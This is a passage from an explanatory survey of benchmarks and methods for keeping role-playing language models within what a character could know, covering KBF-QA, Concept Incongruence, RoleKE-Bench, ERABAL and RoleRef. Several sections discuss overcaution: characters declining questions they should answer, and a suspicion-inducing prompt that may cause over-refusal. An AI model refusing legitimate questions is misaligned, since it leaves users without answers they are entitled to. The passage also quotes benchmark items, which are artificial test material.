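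*TimeChara* also doesn't test changes in how a character thinks. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArcANE*, imagine a former bully who gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry for help. Harry should refuse in the early books and accept in the later ones. The scenario involves no facts about the future, so a model could pass every question in *TimeChara* and still play first-year Harry with the outlook of an older Harry. Across six models, a summary of how the character had changed up to the current chapter worked better than any other information Song and colleagues put in the prompt, including *TimeChara*'s format.

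### Measuring recall and refusal together

KBF-QA (short for "knowledge boundary fidelity"), which Tang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether a character could have learned a fact by a given point in the story. If only time limited a character's knowledge, Inspector Lestrade would know everything that has happened so far in the Sherlock Holmes novel *A Study in Scarlet*, including conversations he never heard. The test has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight books, including *Dracula*, *Treasure Island* and *Paradise Lost*. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge."

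The test has 2,442 questions that test recall and 1,944 that test refusal. For example, Dr Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*, should answer when asked where his patient went after slipping away at night, because he followed him to the grounds of a deserted house. He should decline when asked whom his friend Lucy imitated in private. Lucy wrote in her diary that she would imitate Mina's habit of keeping one, but there is no sign that Seward has learned of this.

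The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

KBF = (2,442 + 1,944) ÷ (2,442 ÷ recall accuracy + 1,944 ÷ refusal accuracy)

The best system in the study answered 68.1% of the recall questions correctly and declined 81.2% of the refusal questions. Its KBF, the harmonic mean of these two accuracies weighted by the number of questions of each type, is 4,386 ÷ (2,442 ÷ 0.681 + 1,944 ÷ 0.812), or 73.3%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. A model that always declined would have a KBF of zero, because Tang and colleagues assign zero when either accuracy is zero.

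The best system is their own, ReverieMem, which gives each character a separate memory. A language model first divides the book into scenes. For each main character in a scene, it writes a first-person summary of what that character did, felt and noticed, without seeing later scenes. It then extracts individual facts from the book and tags each with the characters who could know it. The memory also holds examples of how the character speaks in different moods.

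When asked a question, the system finds relevant scenes in the character's memory and generates follow-up questions about any missing details. It searches for the answers only among facts the character may know. Zhang found that a similar remedy, giving the model only what its character observes, stopped the leak when the hidden fact was in the prompt.

All the systems in the table used the same model, gpt-5-mini. BookWorld is an earlier system for turning books into interactive characters.

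| System | Recall accuracy (%) | Refusal accuracy (%) | KBF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Profile with ordinary retrieval from the book | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without limits on who may know a fact | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem without scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
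| ReverieMem without individual facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |

Ordinary retrieval recalled facts well but handled refusals very poorly, because it found the answer whether or not the character could know it. ReverieMem without its individual facts had the opposite problem and declined almost every question. The two have nearly the same KBF, which combines recall and refusal, so anyone trying to fix a system also needs the two separate scores.

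The limits on who may know a fact clearly matter. Removing them cut refusal accuracy from 81.2% to 49.8%, and recall also fell, perhaps because facts meant for other characters displaced the useful ones. But ReverieMem has an advantage over its rivals because the tags that control what it can retrieve follow the same scheme that decides which questions call for a refusal. Tang and colleagues also checked both themselves, without independent annotators. The result is therefore good evidence that an accurate record of who knows what helps a model decline, but weaker evidence that the system would do as well if someone else decided what each character knows. Scores may also differ for larger models, which are likely to remember more of these books.

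### What a fixed refusal option leaves out

A fixed option makes refusals easy to count, but it also reminds the model that it can decline, a reminder it wouldn't get from a user in conversation. The score also doesn't depend on how the character declines. Seward might say that Lucy never spoke to him of such a thing, or ask in surprise what the user means, and either reply would count the same as the stock sentence. Because the test matches each reply to one of the five options, a reply that declined but mentioned Lucy's diary could probably pass too.

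The score counts leaks and fabrications as the same failure, as does the rejection accuracy that Lu and colleagues used. On the question about Lucy, BookWorld chose Mr Swales, an old man she meets in Whitby. The true answer was Mina, so the model fabricated an answer without leaking the real one, but choosing Mina would have received the same score.

Finally, a character may know only part of an answer, which calls for neither a full answer nor a flat refusal. Hermione can describe the flying car from what Harry and Ron told her, and say that she was not there. A doctor like Seward might have noticed a change in Lucy's habits and suspected the cause. Tang and colleagues discarded questions when it was unclear whether the character could know the answer. This makes the scoring less ambiguous, but users will still ask such questions.

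## Questions about events after the character's death

If a user asks Marilyn Monroe who the 41st US president was, the true answer is George H. W. Bush, who took office in 1989. Monroe died in 1962, so she could not have known. The case resembles the one in which Harry Potter hears about his own marriage, except that Ahn and colleagues told their models where in the story Harry was and not to mention anything later. A user who types only "You are Marilyn Monroe" hasn't specified when the conversation takes place. The user may want answers limited to what Monroe could have known, or may want to hear about later presidents in her voice.

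Monroe is an example in *Concept Incongruence* by Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), who use the title term for a clash between the limits of two concepts. Some clashes make a request impossible, such as drawing a unicorn with two horns, since a unicorn has one horn by definition. A model can carry out the request to Monroe, but in more than one way. Bai and colleagues call this request underspecified because the prompt leaves out information the model needs to know what the user wants.

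### Two readings of the same prompt

On the strict reading, Monroe knows nothing about events after her death, so she should decline questions about them. Bai and colleagues take this as their default. What people know is part of who they are, and a user who only wants the name of a president can ask the model without giving it a role. Strictness matters more when the public might mistake the character's words for the real person's. Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026), in *The Living Library*, describe a life-size digital Theodore Roosevelt who talks to visitors at his presidential library and must not mention anything from after his lifetime. They consider refusals "unengaging", however, so when a visitor asks about social media, the system finds a parallel in Roosevelt's life and he talks about reaching the people through newspapers. They have not measured how often he mentions later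 events by mistake.

A generous reading of the role is that the model speaks in Monroe's voice but uses its own knowledge. It should then answer every question as accurately as it would without a role. The user presumably knows that Monroe is dead, and she could not talk to someone living today anyway, so her ignorance of later presidents may not matter much.

Some people clearly want personas to answer questions about events after the character's death. Zhang Xuefeng, who advised Chinese families on choosing universities, died in March 2026, and developers soon released AI versions of him based on his books, interviews and speeches. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *His Name, Their Judgment*, studied 115 social media posts about them. In one, a student's older sibling describes using such a persona with the current year's admissions plans to draw up a list of courses. A persona that declined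 to discuss anything after March would have been useless to this family. But some commenters doubted that the persona's knowledge would stay current, and one worried that listeners would accept statements the real Zhang would never have made. These are good reasons to tell users where the advice comes from, but they don't show that the family misunderstood role-play.

The words "You are Marilyn Monroe" can be read either way. Bai and colleagues say the desirable behaviour remains an open question and suggest that a model could ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

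### Three measures

Bai and colleagues score replies with three measures:

- The abstention rate is the share of replies that refuse or say that the character lacks the knowledge.
- The answer rate is the share that give an explicit answer, right or wrong.
- Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among replies that did not abstain.

The first two can overlap, because a character can claim ignorance and then answer anyway. Suppose a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, receives ten questions about presidents who took office after her death.

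| Monroe's reply | Number of replies | Abstention | Answer | Used for conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says only that she doesn't know | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Says she doesn't know, then names a president | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names the right president | 3 | No | Yes | Yes, as correct |
| Names the wrong president | 2 | No | Yes | Yes, as incorrect |

The abstention rate is 50% (5 of 10), the answer rate is 80% (8 of 10), and conditional accuracy is 60% (3 of 5). A second model that refused five questions outright and answered the other five as the first model did would have the same abstention rate and accuracy, but its answer rate would be 50%. On the strict reading, the second model did much better because it gave no answer to five questions instead of two.

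GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply abstained, answered, or did both, and it agreed with human labels on 96.3% of a sample of 162. There is no label for a reply that does neither, so a reply in which Monroe changed the subject would probably count as abstaining. The judge's instructions are also inconsistent about hedged answers. If a character says the question is beyond its time but offers a guess, the judge should record both an abstention and an answer. If the character says "But if you must know, I believe it is" and gives a name, the judge should record only an answer. Small differences in wording can therefore change the abstention rate without changing the answer rate.

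### A test with American presidents

The test uses 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Albert Einstein, Harriet Tubman and Elvis Presley. Real people are convenient because their lives follow the same calendar as the events in the questions. One type of question asks for a president by number, such as the 41st, so the model must work out when that president served. The other type asks who was president in a given year, from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after it.

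The prompt gave the character's name, told the model to play the role and added, "Please only output the answer to the questions." The comparison prompt had the same instruction but no role. The instruction keeps replies short and easy to mark, but also pushes the model towards answering. A model that named Bush may have been following it, so the results may understate how often models would decline in ordinary conversation.

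Without a role, all four models answered every question correctly. When playing a character, they rarely abstained on questions about events after the character's death. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18.7% of these questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6%. Both abstained less often on questions about the character's lifetime, where they should never abstain on either reading. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano abstained on less than 3% of the questions about each period.

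Abstentions often still included an answer. According to the study's project page, Llama gave an answer to 93.8% of the questions about later events and Claude to 92.6%. Claude therefore withheld an answer slightly more often than Llama, although its abstention rate was only about half as high. In one reply, Marie Curie says she doesn't know who the 46th president is and will ask her husband, who tells her it is Joe Biden.

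On the strict reading, a character should decline questions about events after its death, and all four models fail, with Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano the worst. On the generous reading, the user wants an answer anyway, and those two come close to providing what the user wants because they answer more than 97% of the questions whatever the date. Their main fault is then accuracy, which fell from 100% to about 92% when they played a role. The abstention rate doesn't show which behaviour the user wanted, so calling a low rate a failure assumes the strict reading.

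Llama's accuracy also fell to 92%, while Claude's barely changed. Accuracy also dropped when the models played six living people, including Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, so the character's death can't be the whole cause. The drop is a problem on both readings, since even a Monroe limited to what she knew in life should know the presidents of her lifetime.

### How models represent death and dates

Bai and colleagues found that Llama and Claude abstained gradually more often as the questions moved past the year of death. If a model applied the strict rule but had the wrong year of death, it would switch suddenly from answering to declining at the wrong date. To follow the rule, a model has to date the event, recall when the character died and compare the two dates. When a question names a year, the model doesn't need to date the event, so Bai and colleagues looked for problems in the other two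 steps.

One study used probes on Llama and Gemma. A probe is a simple statistical model that learns to predict one fact, such as whether a person is dead, from the numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt. If the probe predicts the fact well, those numbers contain the information in a form that is easy to read, though the language model may not use it.

The first probe classified people as dead or alive, using 1,000 of each. It was right almost 100% of the time on Llama when the prompt was "Tell me something about" a person, and about 85% of the time when the prompt was "You are" that person. Further probes tested whether the models represented a person as dead or alive in a particular year. These were less accurate the closer the year was to the person's death, whether or not the model was playing a role. That fits the gradual change in the replies and resembles Ahn and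 colleagues' finding that models make more mistakes about events soon after the character's point in time.

Bai and colleagues also asked Llama directly, without a role. It correctly said whether a person was dead or alive every time and gave the right year of death about 91% of the time. In the role, these figures fell to 88.9% and 84%. They treat this as a sign that role-play weakens the model's grasp of death. But a model playing Monroe faithfully would say that she is alive and that she doesn't know when she will die. Faithful role-play may therefore explain some of the "wrong" replies, and perhaps part of the probe's difficulty.

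A lack of knowledge also can't explain most of the failures to abstain. Llama could usually state when its character died, but it abstained on fewer than one in five questions about later events. A simpler explanation is that nobody had instructed it to decline these questions.

For the loss of accuracy, Bai and colleagues tested how well a probe could read a year from the model's activity. The probe's weights W minimise

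‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where Y holds the true years and A the model's internal activity. The first term is the error in the predicted years, and the second keeps the weights small. On questions about presidents' terms, the typical error (the root mean square error) rose from 2.6 years without a role to 10.8 with one for Llama, and from 2.2 to 5.4 for Gemma. The predicted order of events stayed almost the same, so Bai and colleagues conclude that role-play shifts the model's dates without scrambling them. They trained a separate probe on the role-play prompts, which could have learned to correct a shift that was the same for every character. The size of the shift therefore probably varies between characters.

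The evidence that this shift causes the wrong answers is weaker. When asked whether a work of art or entertainment came out in a given year, Llama was right 85.0% of the time without a role and 38.6% with one, but the corresponding probe error rose only from 7.3 years to 7.7. An accuracy of 38.6% is also worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests a cause other than vague dates. For instance, characters may have said "no" about works that appeared after their deaths, which would be reasonable in character but wrong under this scoring.

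Playing a role can lower a model's accuracy even on questions unrelated to dates. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that even the expert persona that hurt accuracy least in its tests reduced a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

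### Stating the rule

Bai and colleagues then gave the model the character's year of death in a prompt and told it to compare that year with the year of the event, abstain if the event came later, and otherwise answer correctly. The table shows the effect on the two models they report most fully. The first two measures cover questions about events after the character's death.

| Model and prompt | Abstention rate (%) | Answer rate (%) | Conditional accuracy (%) |
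|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain role | 18.7 | 93.8 | 92.0 |
| Llama, explicit rule | 94.2 | 10.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, plain role | 0.7 | Over 97 | 91.8 |
| Gemma, explicit rule | 68.0 | 32.0 | 83.9 |

Abstention rose by 88.4 percentage points for Claude and 87.4 for GPT-4.1 nano. Models that had seemed unable to stay within a character's lifetime could mostly do so when prompted to. However, the prompt changed several things at once, so the gain may come from the rule, the year of death or the instruction to compare dates. The answer rate is still necessary because Claude's abstention rate reached about 98%, yet it still answered about 18% of the questions.

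Bai and colleagues argue that the explicit rule reduces accuracy because it immerses the model more deeply in the role and further distorts its representation of time. Their probes do show slightly larger errors under this rule. But conditional accuracy leaves out abstentions, so the two prompts are not scored on the same questions. The score under the plain prompt includes many answers about later presidents. Most of these drop out under the explicit rule, so questions about the character's lifetime make up more of the total. If the models were less accurate about earlier presidents than later ones when role-playing, the score would fall even if the explicit rule did not make their answers worse.

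The rule also doesn't specify how the character should decline. A model that compares dates may have Monroe say that she died in 1962. The scoring accepts this answer, but a living Monroe could not give it. If the user wants Monroe as she was in the summer of 1962, she might reply that Mr Kennedy is only the thirty-fifth president. A developer who wants this kind of reply should state the date of the conversation as well as the limit on her knowledge. One who wants her familiar voice answering present-day questions should say that instead. Researchers can avoid the same ambiguity by stating the behaviour they want in the prompt before they score it.

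### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the presidents test on newer models. A related 2026 test by Han and colleagues included GPT-5.5. Its models sometimes answered questions about subjects they had denied knowing, but less often when the subjects were modern concepts than when they were names from outside the character's world. The test was easier than asking Monroe about the years just after 1962, because its historical characters lived before 1900 and every question came with an option to decline.

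Other researchers drop the character and tell a model to act as if its knowledge ended on a certain date. One prompt in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells the model that, however familiar a later fact feels, "you must assume you never learned it". *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested such prompts only on events that the model could date correctly, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The models still often used later knowledge, and two of the prompts tended to work better when the cutoff was further from the event. The most successful prompt at every distance stated the role more strongly and had the model recall information relevant to the question.

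## Questions that assume something false or unknown about the character

Some questions make a claim about the character that may be wrong. For example, a user might ask Martin Luther King Jr. whether his father was Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python. King knows who his father was, so he can correct the user. But he can't know what Python is, because it first appeared 23 years after his death. He could reasonably deny the claim, say he has never heard of van Rossum, or do both.

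The question comes from RoleKE-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues built to test how models respond to errors about the character they are playing. It has 990 questions for the nine characters Shao and colleagues used, including Martin Luther King, Newton, Socrates and Hermione Granger. Half the questions contain a mistake the character could correct, and the other half contain a concept the character could never have encountered.

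### One memory, two false versions

GPT-4o first read each character's Wikipedia article in pieces and turned it into short first-person statements, such as Newton's "I am a mathematician". Zhang and colleagues called these statements memories and sorted them into events, relationships, attitudes and identity, following a psychological theory of how people remember their own lives.

GPT-4o then made two false copies of each memory. For the first, it changed a small detail to something else from the character's own world. For the second, it received two academic subjects picked at random from a list of 361 that included nanotechnology and cloud computing, and used them to insert something the character could not know. Finally, it turned both copies into yes-or-no questions.

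| True memory | Question with a correctable error | Question with an unknown concept |
|---|---|---|
| He took his BA at Cambridge in August 1665 | Did he take it at Cambridge in August 1663? | Did he take it at Tsinghua in August 1665? |
| He is a mathematician | Is he a naturalist? | Is he a large language model algorithm engineer? |

Three graduate students checked the material at each stage, and Zhang and colleagues kept only what all three accepted. If one false copy of a memory was faulty, they dropped the other too. This left 495 memories, 55 for each character. Some of the errors are still debatable. For example, "naturalist" could also mean a student of natural philosophy in Newton's day, so Newton might have agreed that he was one.

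### What the judge accepts

The judge model, DeepSeek-V2, receives the true memory, the question and the reply, then writes an explanation and answers yes or no. A model's score is the percentage of yes verdicts, averaged over three evaluations. Zhang and colleagues avoided using GPT-4o as the judge because it had written the questions and might be biased towards its own output. DeepSeek-V2 was also much cheaper.

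The judge applies a different rule to each kind of question. If a question contains an error that can be corrected, the reply has to identify the error and give the true fact. A model playing Newton that says only that 1663 is wrong should therefore fail.

If the question contains an unknown concept, the character has to recognise that it is beyond their knowledge and show "confusion or curiosity". A reply fails if the character misses the problem or explains it in a way that is untrue to them. The judge's instructions give the example of a character who says they don't know about something because it is "beyond my era". This is sensible, since people can't tell that a word they have never heard belongs to a later century. Edward III's remark about conflicts "centuries later", which passed as a refusal in Lu and colleagues' test, would fail under this rule.

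### Martin Luther King and the creator of Python

When Llama 3 8B played King from a plain prompt, it replied that he was not the son of Guido van Rossum, "the creator of the Python programming language", and named his real father. Everything in this reply is true. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a failure, because King shows no surprise at the name or at Python. In their view, the model failed to realise that van Rossum and Python were not from King's era. (Van Rossum was in fact born in 1956, 12 years before King died, though a man 27 years younger than King could hardly be his father.)

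King's denial only repeats what the user has just told him and adds nothing about van Rossum. Newton's denial about Marie Curie is a leak, because the user had called her only a "brilliant scientist" and the model itself added her work in physics and chemistry.

A character who repeats an unknown term while correcting the user can still sound wrong. A man who hears that his father invented a "programming language" called Python would probably ask what the user is talking about, and King's calm correction makes Python seem familiar to him. A bare denial also isn't evidence that the model detected the unknown concept, since it could have rejected the claim just by knowing who King's father was. Zhang and colleagues take such denials as a sign that models can't detect unknown concepts, but a model may detect that Python is out of place and still answer the question about King's father.

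King's reply seems unlikely to harm the user, who learns the truth about King's family and nothing false about anyone else. A bewildered reply could be less useful if it left out the correction. King's reply could, however, weaken the performance. Future models trained on thousands of such calm denials might also plausibly learn to treat every modern name as familiar, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on such replies to test this.

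The rule also requires the character to show confusion where a real person might not. If someone asked Newton whether he took his degree at Tsinghua, "No, at Cambridge" would be a natural answer. It reveals nothing Newton couldn't have known, but the judge should fail it because it shows neither confusion nor curiosity.

### Can a judge apply this rule consistently?

Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, DeepSeek-V2, with human labels on 200 replies and reported accuracy close to 100%. Its average scores barely changed between evaluations. The judge can evidently follow the instructions on most replies, but the check doesn't show how it did on borderline ones.

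The standard for a correct response varies. *Revealing the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors in LLM Role-Playing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same paper, gives the correct response to an unknown concept as "to express doubt or refusal", but the judge's instructions mention only confusion and curiosity. A King who dismissed the question as nonsense and refused to discuss it would meet the first description, but perhaps not the second.

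Repeating the user's words doesn't separate passes from failures either. In one reply that Zhang and colleagues praise, King asks, "Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python?" He repeats nearly as much as in the failed reply, but he passes because he then says he doesn't know the name. A character may only hint that something is unfamiliar, though. In the paper's first version, Socrates says "whatever those may be" about market demands, and Zhang and colleagues fault him for overlooking the anachronism. Another reader could take the same words as a sign that he had noticed it.

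A clearer rule would score each reply separately on three criteria: it does not accept the false claim, it does not add facts the character couldn't know, and it makes the character's ignorance clear. King's denial would meet the first two and fail the third. Other scoring rules treat the same denial differently.

### How the models did

Most of the 21 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe that generation. The table shows, for nine of the models, the percentage of replies that the judge accepted.

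| Model | Correctable errors (%) | Unknown concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 32.66 | 64.98 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 43.1 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.00 | 58.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 46.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.24 | 52.19 |
| ERNIE-Character, built for role-play | 20.13 | 43.03 |
| Qwen2 7B | 14.81 | 30.17 |
| CharacterGLM, built for role-play | 17.10 | 28.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.77 | 25.25 |

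The paper's averages for the two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, can't be right, so the table uses recalculated ones. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1 an average of 60.35% on correctable errors, which is higher than any of its scores on the four kinds of memory (42.56% to 57.49%). The table weights the four scores by the number of questions of each kind, a method that reproduces the published averages for GPT-4o. On these figures, DeepSeek-R1 was the best at correctable errors, but only about two points ahead of GPT-4o.

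Llama 3 70B had the best score on unknown concepts, 64.98%. GPT-4o scored 52.19%, but this single score doesn't distinguish between the kinds of replies in the other 48% of cases. Some may have accepted the false claim, some may have denied it but leaked other facts, and others may have been plain denials like King's.

Every model did worse on correctable errors than on unknown concepts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models overlook a small mistake in an otherwise accurate question. To support this, they plotted the internal activity of Llama 3 8B as it processed three versions of each question. The accurate questions overlapped with those containing correctable errors, while questions with unknown concepts were easier to tell apart. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because a model only has to sound puzzled to pass a question with an unknown concept, but needs the exact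 fact, such as the year of Newton's degree, to pass one with a correctable error.

Scores also depended on the kind of memory. GPT-4o passed 69.05% of the time when the unknown concept was part of a relationship, but only 24.29% when it was part of an attitude. When asked for an opinion, the models apparently gave one instead of asking what the subject was. For correctable errors, GPT-4o did best on identity (58.94%) and worst on events (39.33%), where the error may be as small as a changed date.

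### Recalling related facts, then doubting the question

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt, makes the model do some work before it replies:

1. The model describes in the first person who its character is.
2. It reads the question but doesn't answer it. Instead, it states three true memories related to the question. The system uses each one to search the character's Wikipedia article and retrieves the matching passages.
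3. With these passages in its prompt, the model voices the character's private doubts about the question. The prompt says that "a malicious person" asked it and encourages the model to look for anything that contradicts the character's memories or era.
4. The model writes its reply using the self-description, the passages, the doubts and some examples of good replies.

In one test, a user asks Beethoven whether he remembers his friend Karl Amenda teaching him the violin and viola. Amenda was a friend, but the teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. Given a plain prompt, Llama 3 8B had Beethoven fondly recall Amenda's lessons. When the system searched the article using the question, Beethoven named a third man, Ignaz Schuppanzigh. When the system used recollection and doubt, he named Rovantini. Recollection searches using the model's own memories, so the false detail in the question has less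 influence over what the system finds.

The next table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, including versions of the method with one step removed.

| Method | Correctable errors (%) | Unknown concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23.77 | 25.25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22.83 | 22.63 |
| Revising its own reply | 23.84 | 26.26 |
| Four example pairs | 26.26 | 61.41 |
| Retrieval | 47.07 | 28.48 |
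| Retrieval and example pairs | 64.04 | 82.22 |
| Recollection and doubt | 74.14 | 85.86 |
| The same, without recollection | 61.82 | 80.61 |
| The same, without doubt | 67.68 | 83.64 |

Both steps helped GPT-3.5, mostly with correctable errors. The pattern was similar for the two small models that Zhang and colleagues tested in full. Removing either step from Llama 3 8B cut its score on correctable errors from 64.85% to about 40%, but lowered its score on unknown concepts by only two or three points. The steps also seem to depend on each other. Without the doubt step, Llama scored 41.82% on correctable errors, below the 53.13% it scored with ordinary retrieval and examples.

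Stronger models also improved. In a comparison that used only the questions for Beethoven and Caesar, GPT-4o's score rose from 44.55% to 83.64% on correctable errors and from 71.82% to 100% on unknown concepts.

Every question that Zhang and colleagues scored contains an error, so the test can't detect over-refusal. A prompt that blames a malicious person for the question could easily make a character too suspicious. For example, Newton did make an enemy of the astronomer John Flamsteed, so a user who asks about their quarrel should get an answer. Zhang and colleagues had already turned 495 true memories into questions to study Llama's internal activity. Scoring the replies to those questions would have shown how often the remedy causes over-refusal or makes a character deny its own past.

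### Knowing the limit or knowing the expected reply

Each of the four example pairs consists of a question and a good reply, and none of the questions appear in the test. The examples more than doubled GPT-3.5's score on unknown concepts, from 25.25% to 61.41%, but raised its score on correctable errors by less than three points. Qwen2 7B also improved more on unknown concepts, from 30.17% to 62.02%, than on correctable errors, from 14.81% to 20.20%.

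Four examples can't teach a model which of hundreds of concepts King, Newton or Cleopatra could have known, so GPT-3.5 must already have had enough information to recognise many of them as out of place. The examples showed it how to respond. Given the same examples, Llama 3 8B replied as King that he was "not familiar with this Guido van Rossum you speak of". By contrast, the retrieved passages, which supplied facts about the character but no example replies, nearly doubled GPT-3.5's score on correctable errors and hardly affected its score on unknown concepts.

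A model's low score on unknown concepts under a plain prompt is weak evidence that it can't identify the limits of the character's knowledge. The plain prompt tells the model to use the character's tone and vocabulary and to "know all of the knowledge" of the character, but not how to respond to something unfamiliar. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that models that rarely declined questions about later presidents mostly declined them once the prompt included the rule.

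Besides teaching a model how to word its reply, the examples may prompt it to check each name against the character's era. To separate the two effects, researchers could instruct the model to express unfamiliarity without giving it examples, or score plain denials separately. The examples mainly changed GPT-3.5's wording if most of its failures were echoes like King's, but they also made it more careful if most of those failures accepted the false claim or added facts.

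Either way, this helps developers, because a few examples take little effort to produce. Correctable errors are harder to handle because the model needs the right facts as well as the right manner.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues put up to three similar flawed questions before the one they scored. Qwen2 7B got better at unknown concepts, passing 45.49% of the time on the third question, compared with 30.17% when asked the question alone. Llama 3 8B got worse, falling from 58.18% to 48.68% on the second question, then recovered only partly. With recollection and doubt applied to the last question, both models stayed above 80%.

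### Training on tampered facts

In *ERABAL*, Tang, Ou and colleagues (2024) had also built questions from altered character facts, but used them to train models. Their system generated whole conversations and hid false assumptions in friendly remarks. If a character has just married and has no children, the user might praise how he has educated his children. If the character lives in ancient Greece, the user might wonder why such a great traveller never goes by plane. The system avoided blunt questions that state the character's situation, because they are too easy.

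GPT-4 chose a fact from the character's description, changed it, and wrote a remark that assumed the changed version was true. It then wrote one reply based on the true fact and another based on the false one. For the true reply, it had to identify the false information and respond in character, but the reply did not have to sound confused. For example, a man with no children should make that clear when a remark assumes he has them, and a flat refusal would be of little use. Models were trained first on the conversations with true replies, then on pairs of true and false replies, with the true reply marked as preferred.

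People checked a tenth of the conversations and found that 80% of the trick remarks implied the false information and 74% hid it completely. The rest were mostly ordinary conversation, which Tang and colleagues considered harmless for training.

They tested the method on 500 conversations with 90 characters. Baichuan2 13B's "boundary" score rose from 0.44 to 0.62 and Mistral 7B's from 0.45 to 0.61. Training on questions like Lu and colleagues' contrastive ones, which one character can answer and another can't, raised the scores only to 0.48 and 0.52. To produce these scores, GPT-4 read each reply and chose which of four characters had given it, so random guessing would score 0.25. The scores therefore don't measure refusal or correction. A Greek who said he preferred walking to flying might be easy to identify even though he had accepted that planes exist.

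On Lu and colleagues' rejection test, Baichuan2's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.88 and Mistral's from 0.77 to 0.89 after both stages of training on a larger set of conversations. Practice at correcting hidden mistakes therefore seems to help a model decline openly out-of-scope questions too. Liu and colleagues later gave false premises their own category in RoleRef, alongside other kinds of questions that a character should refuse.

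## A graded scale for refusals, tested on Gandalf and other characters

A model playing Gandalf may refuse every question about Harry Potter but still accept a false claim about Gandalf's own journey. Liu and colleagues built RoleRef to compare such cases in one test. They asked the same characters several kinds of question and scored each reply on nine scales from 0 to 2, rather than as pass or fail. They also included ordinary questions that the character can answer, because their definition of refusal ability covers refusing too often as well as failing to refuse. They first released the work in September 2024 and published the final version in July 2025.

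### Four kinds of conflict

RoleRef has four kinds of question that call for a refusal. The table shows an example of each for Gandalf, with an ordinary question for comparison.

| Kind of question | Name in RoleRef | Example | What Gandalf should do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another fictional world | Role setting conflict | Why did Aunt Petunia dye Dudley's old clothes grey instead of buying Harry Potter new ones? | Say he doesn't know what the user is talking about | 16,455 |
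| Contradicts the profile | Role profile conflict | How can I become as omnipotent as you? | Say he is not omnipotent | 2,177 |
| False premise | Factual knowledge conflict | How did you use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders? | Say he used no such spells | 12,189 |
| Missed event | Absent knowledge conflict | Were you there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo and his friends? | Say he was not there | 2,104 |
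| Ordinary | Non-conflict | How did you feel when you first saw Frodo? | Answer | 11,838 |

Only the first of these conflicts calls for a refusal in the everyday sense. Gandalf can answer the question about Goldberry with a plain "no", and he can correct the user about the spells. Liu and colleagues also count these replies as "refusals", which causes problems when they score the responses.

They describe the first two kinds as conflicts with contextual knowledge, because the prompt includes a profile of the character. Gandalf's profile, for example, states that he is not omnipotent. The other two are conflicts with parametric knowledge, because the profile doesn't record who was present at each farewell, and the model has to rely on what it learned about the book in training. This division is slightly too simple, because Gandalf's profile doesn't mention Aunt Petunia either, so the model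 needs some knowledge from training to recognize that she doesn't belong in his world.

GPT-4o wrote most of the material in RoleRef. For questions about another world, Liu and colleagues took ordinary questions for characters in a different series and had GPT-4o write the refusals. For questions that contradict the profile, they split each profile into single facts and had GPT-4o falsify them. It could swap a person, object, place or action, invent someone who wasn't there, change what the character knew, or replace a word with its opposite. For questions with false premises, GPT-4o worked from summaries of the novels. RoleRef also draws on *TimeChara*, but has no category for events later in the story.

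In a hand check of 100 examples, all the questions were fluent and 96 had supporting evidence in the source. In 93, the reference reply was of the right kind (a refusal or an answer). The other seven matter because Liu and colleagues also trained models on the reference replies.

### Nine scores for one reply

Two of the nine scales measure refusal directly.

| Score | Refusal to answer | Awareness of false |
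|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not recognise the need to refuse | Does not recognise the false information |
| 1 | Recognises the need but does not refuse | Recognises it but does not clarify the error |
| 2 | Recognises the need and clearly refuses | Recognises it and correctly clarifies the error |

Each scale suits some questions better than others. The question about Aunt Petunia contains no false information, so Gandalf has no error to correct. The question about invisibility spells contains an error, but once Gandalf has corrected it, he has no reason to refuse as well.

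Four of the remaining scales measure how well the reply fits the character's background, speaking style, personality and abilities. The last three measure whether it is relevant to the question, useful and factually correct. Some of these scales can favour answering over refusing. To get 2 for usefulness, a reply must have "perfectly answered the question", which a refusal can't literally do. A Gandalf who correctly named the killer of Harry Potter's parents could get 2 for factual accuracy, though he should get 0 for abilities, because that scale penalises answers beyond what the character could give. An evasive reply should score badly on relevance, because a reply gets 0 there if it is unrelated to the question and neither refuses nor answers correctly.

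### What the average leaves unclear

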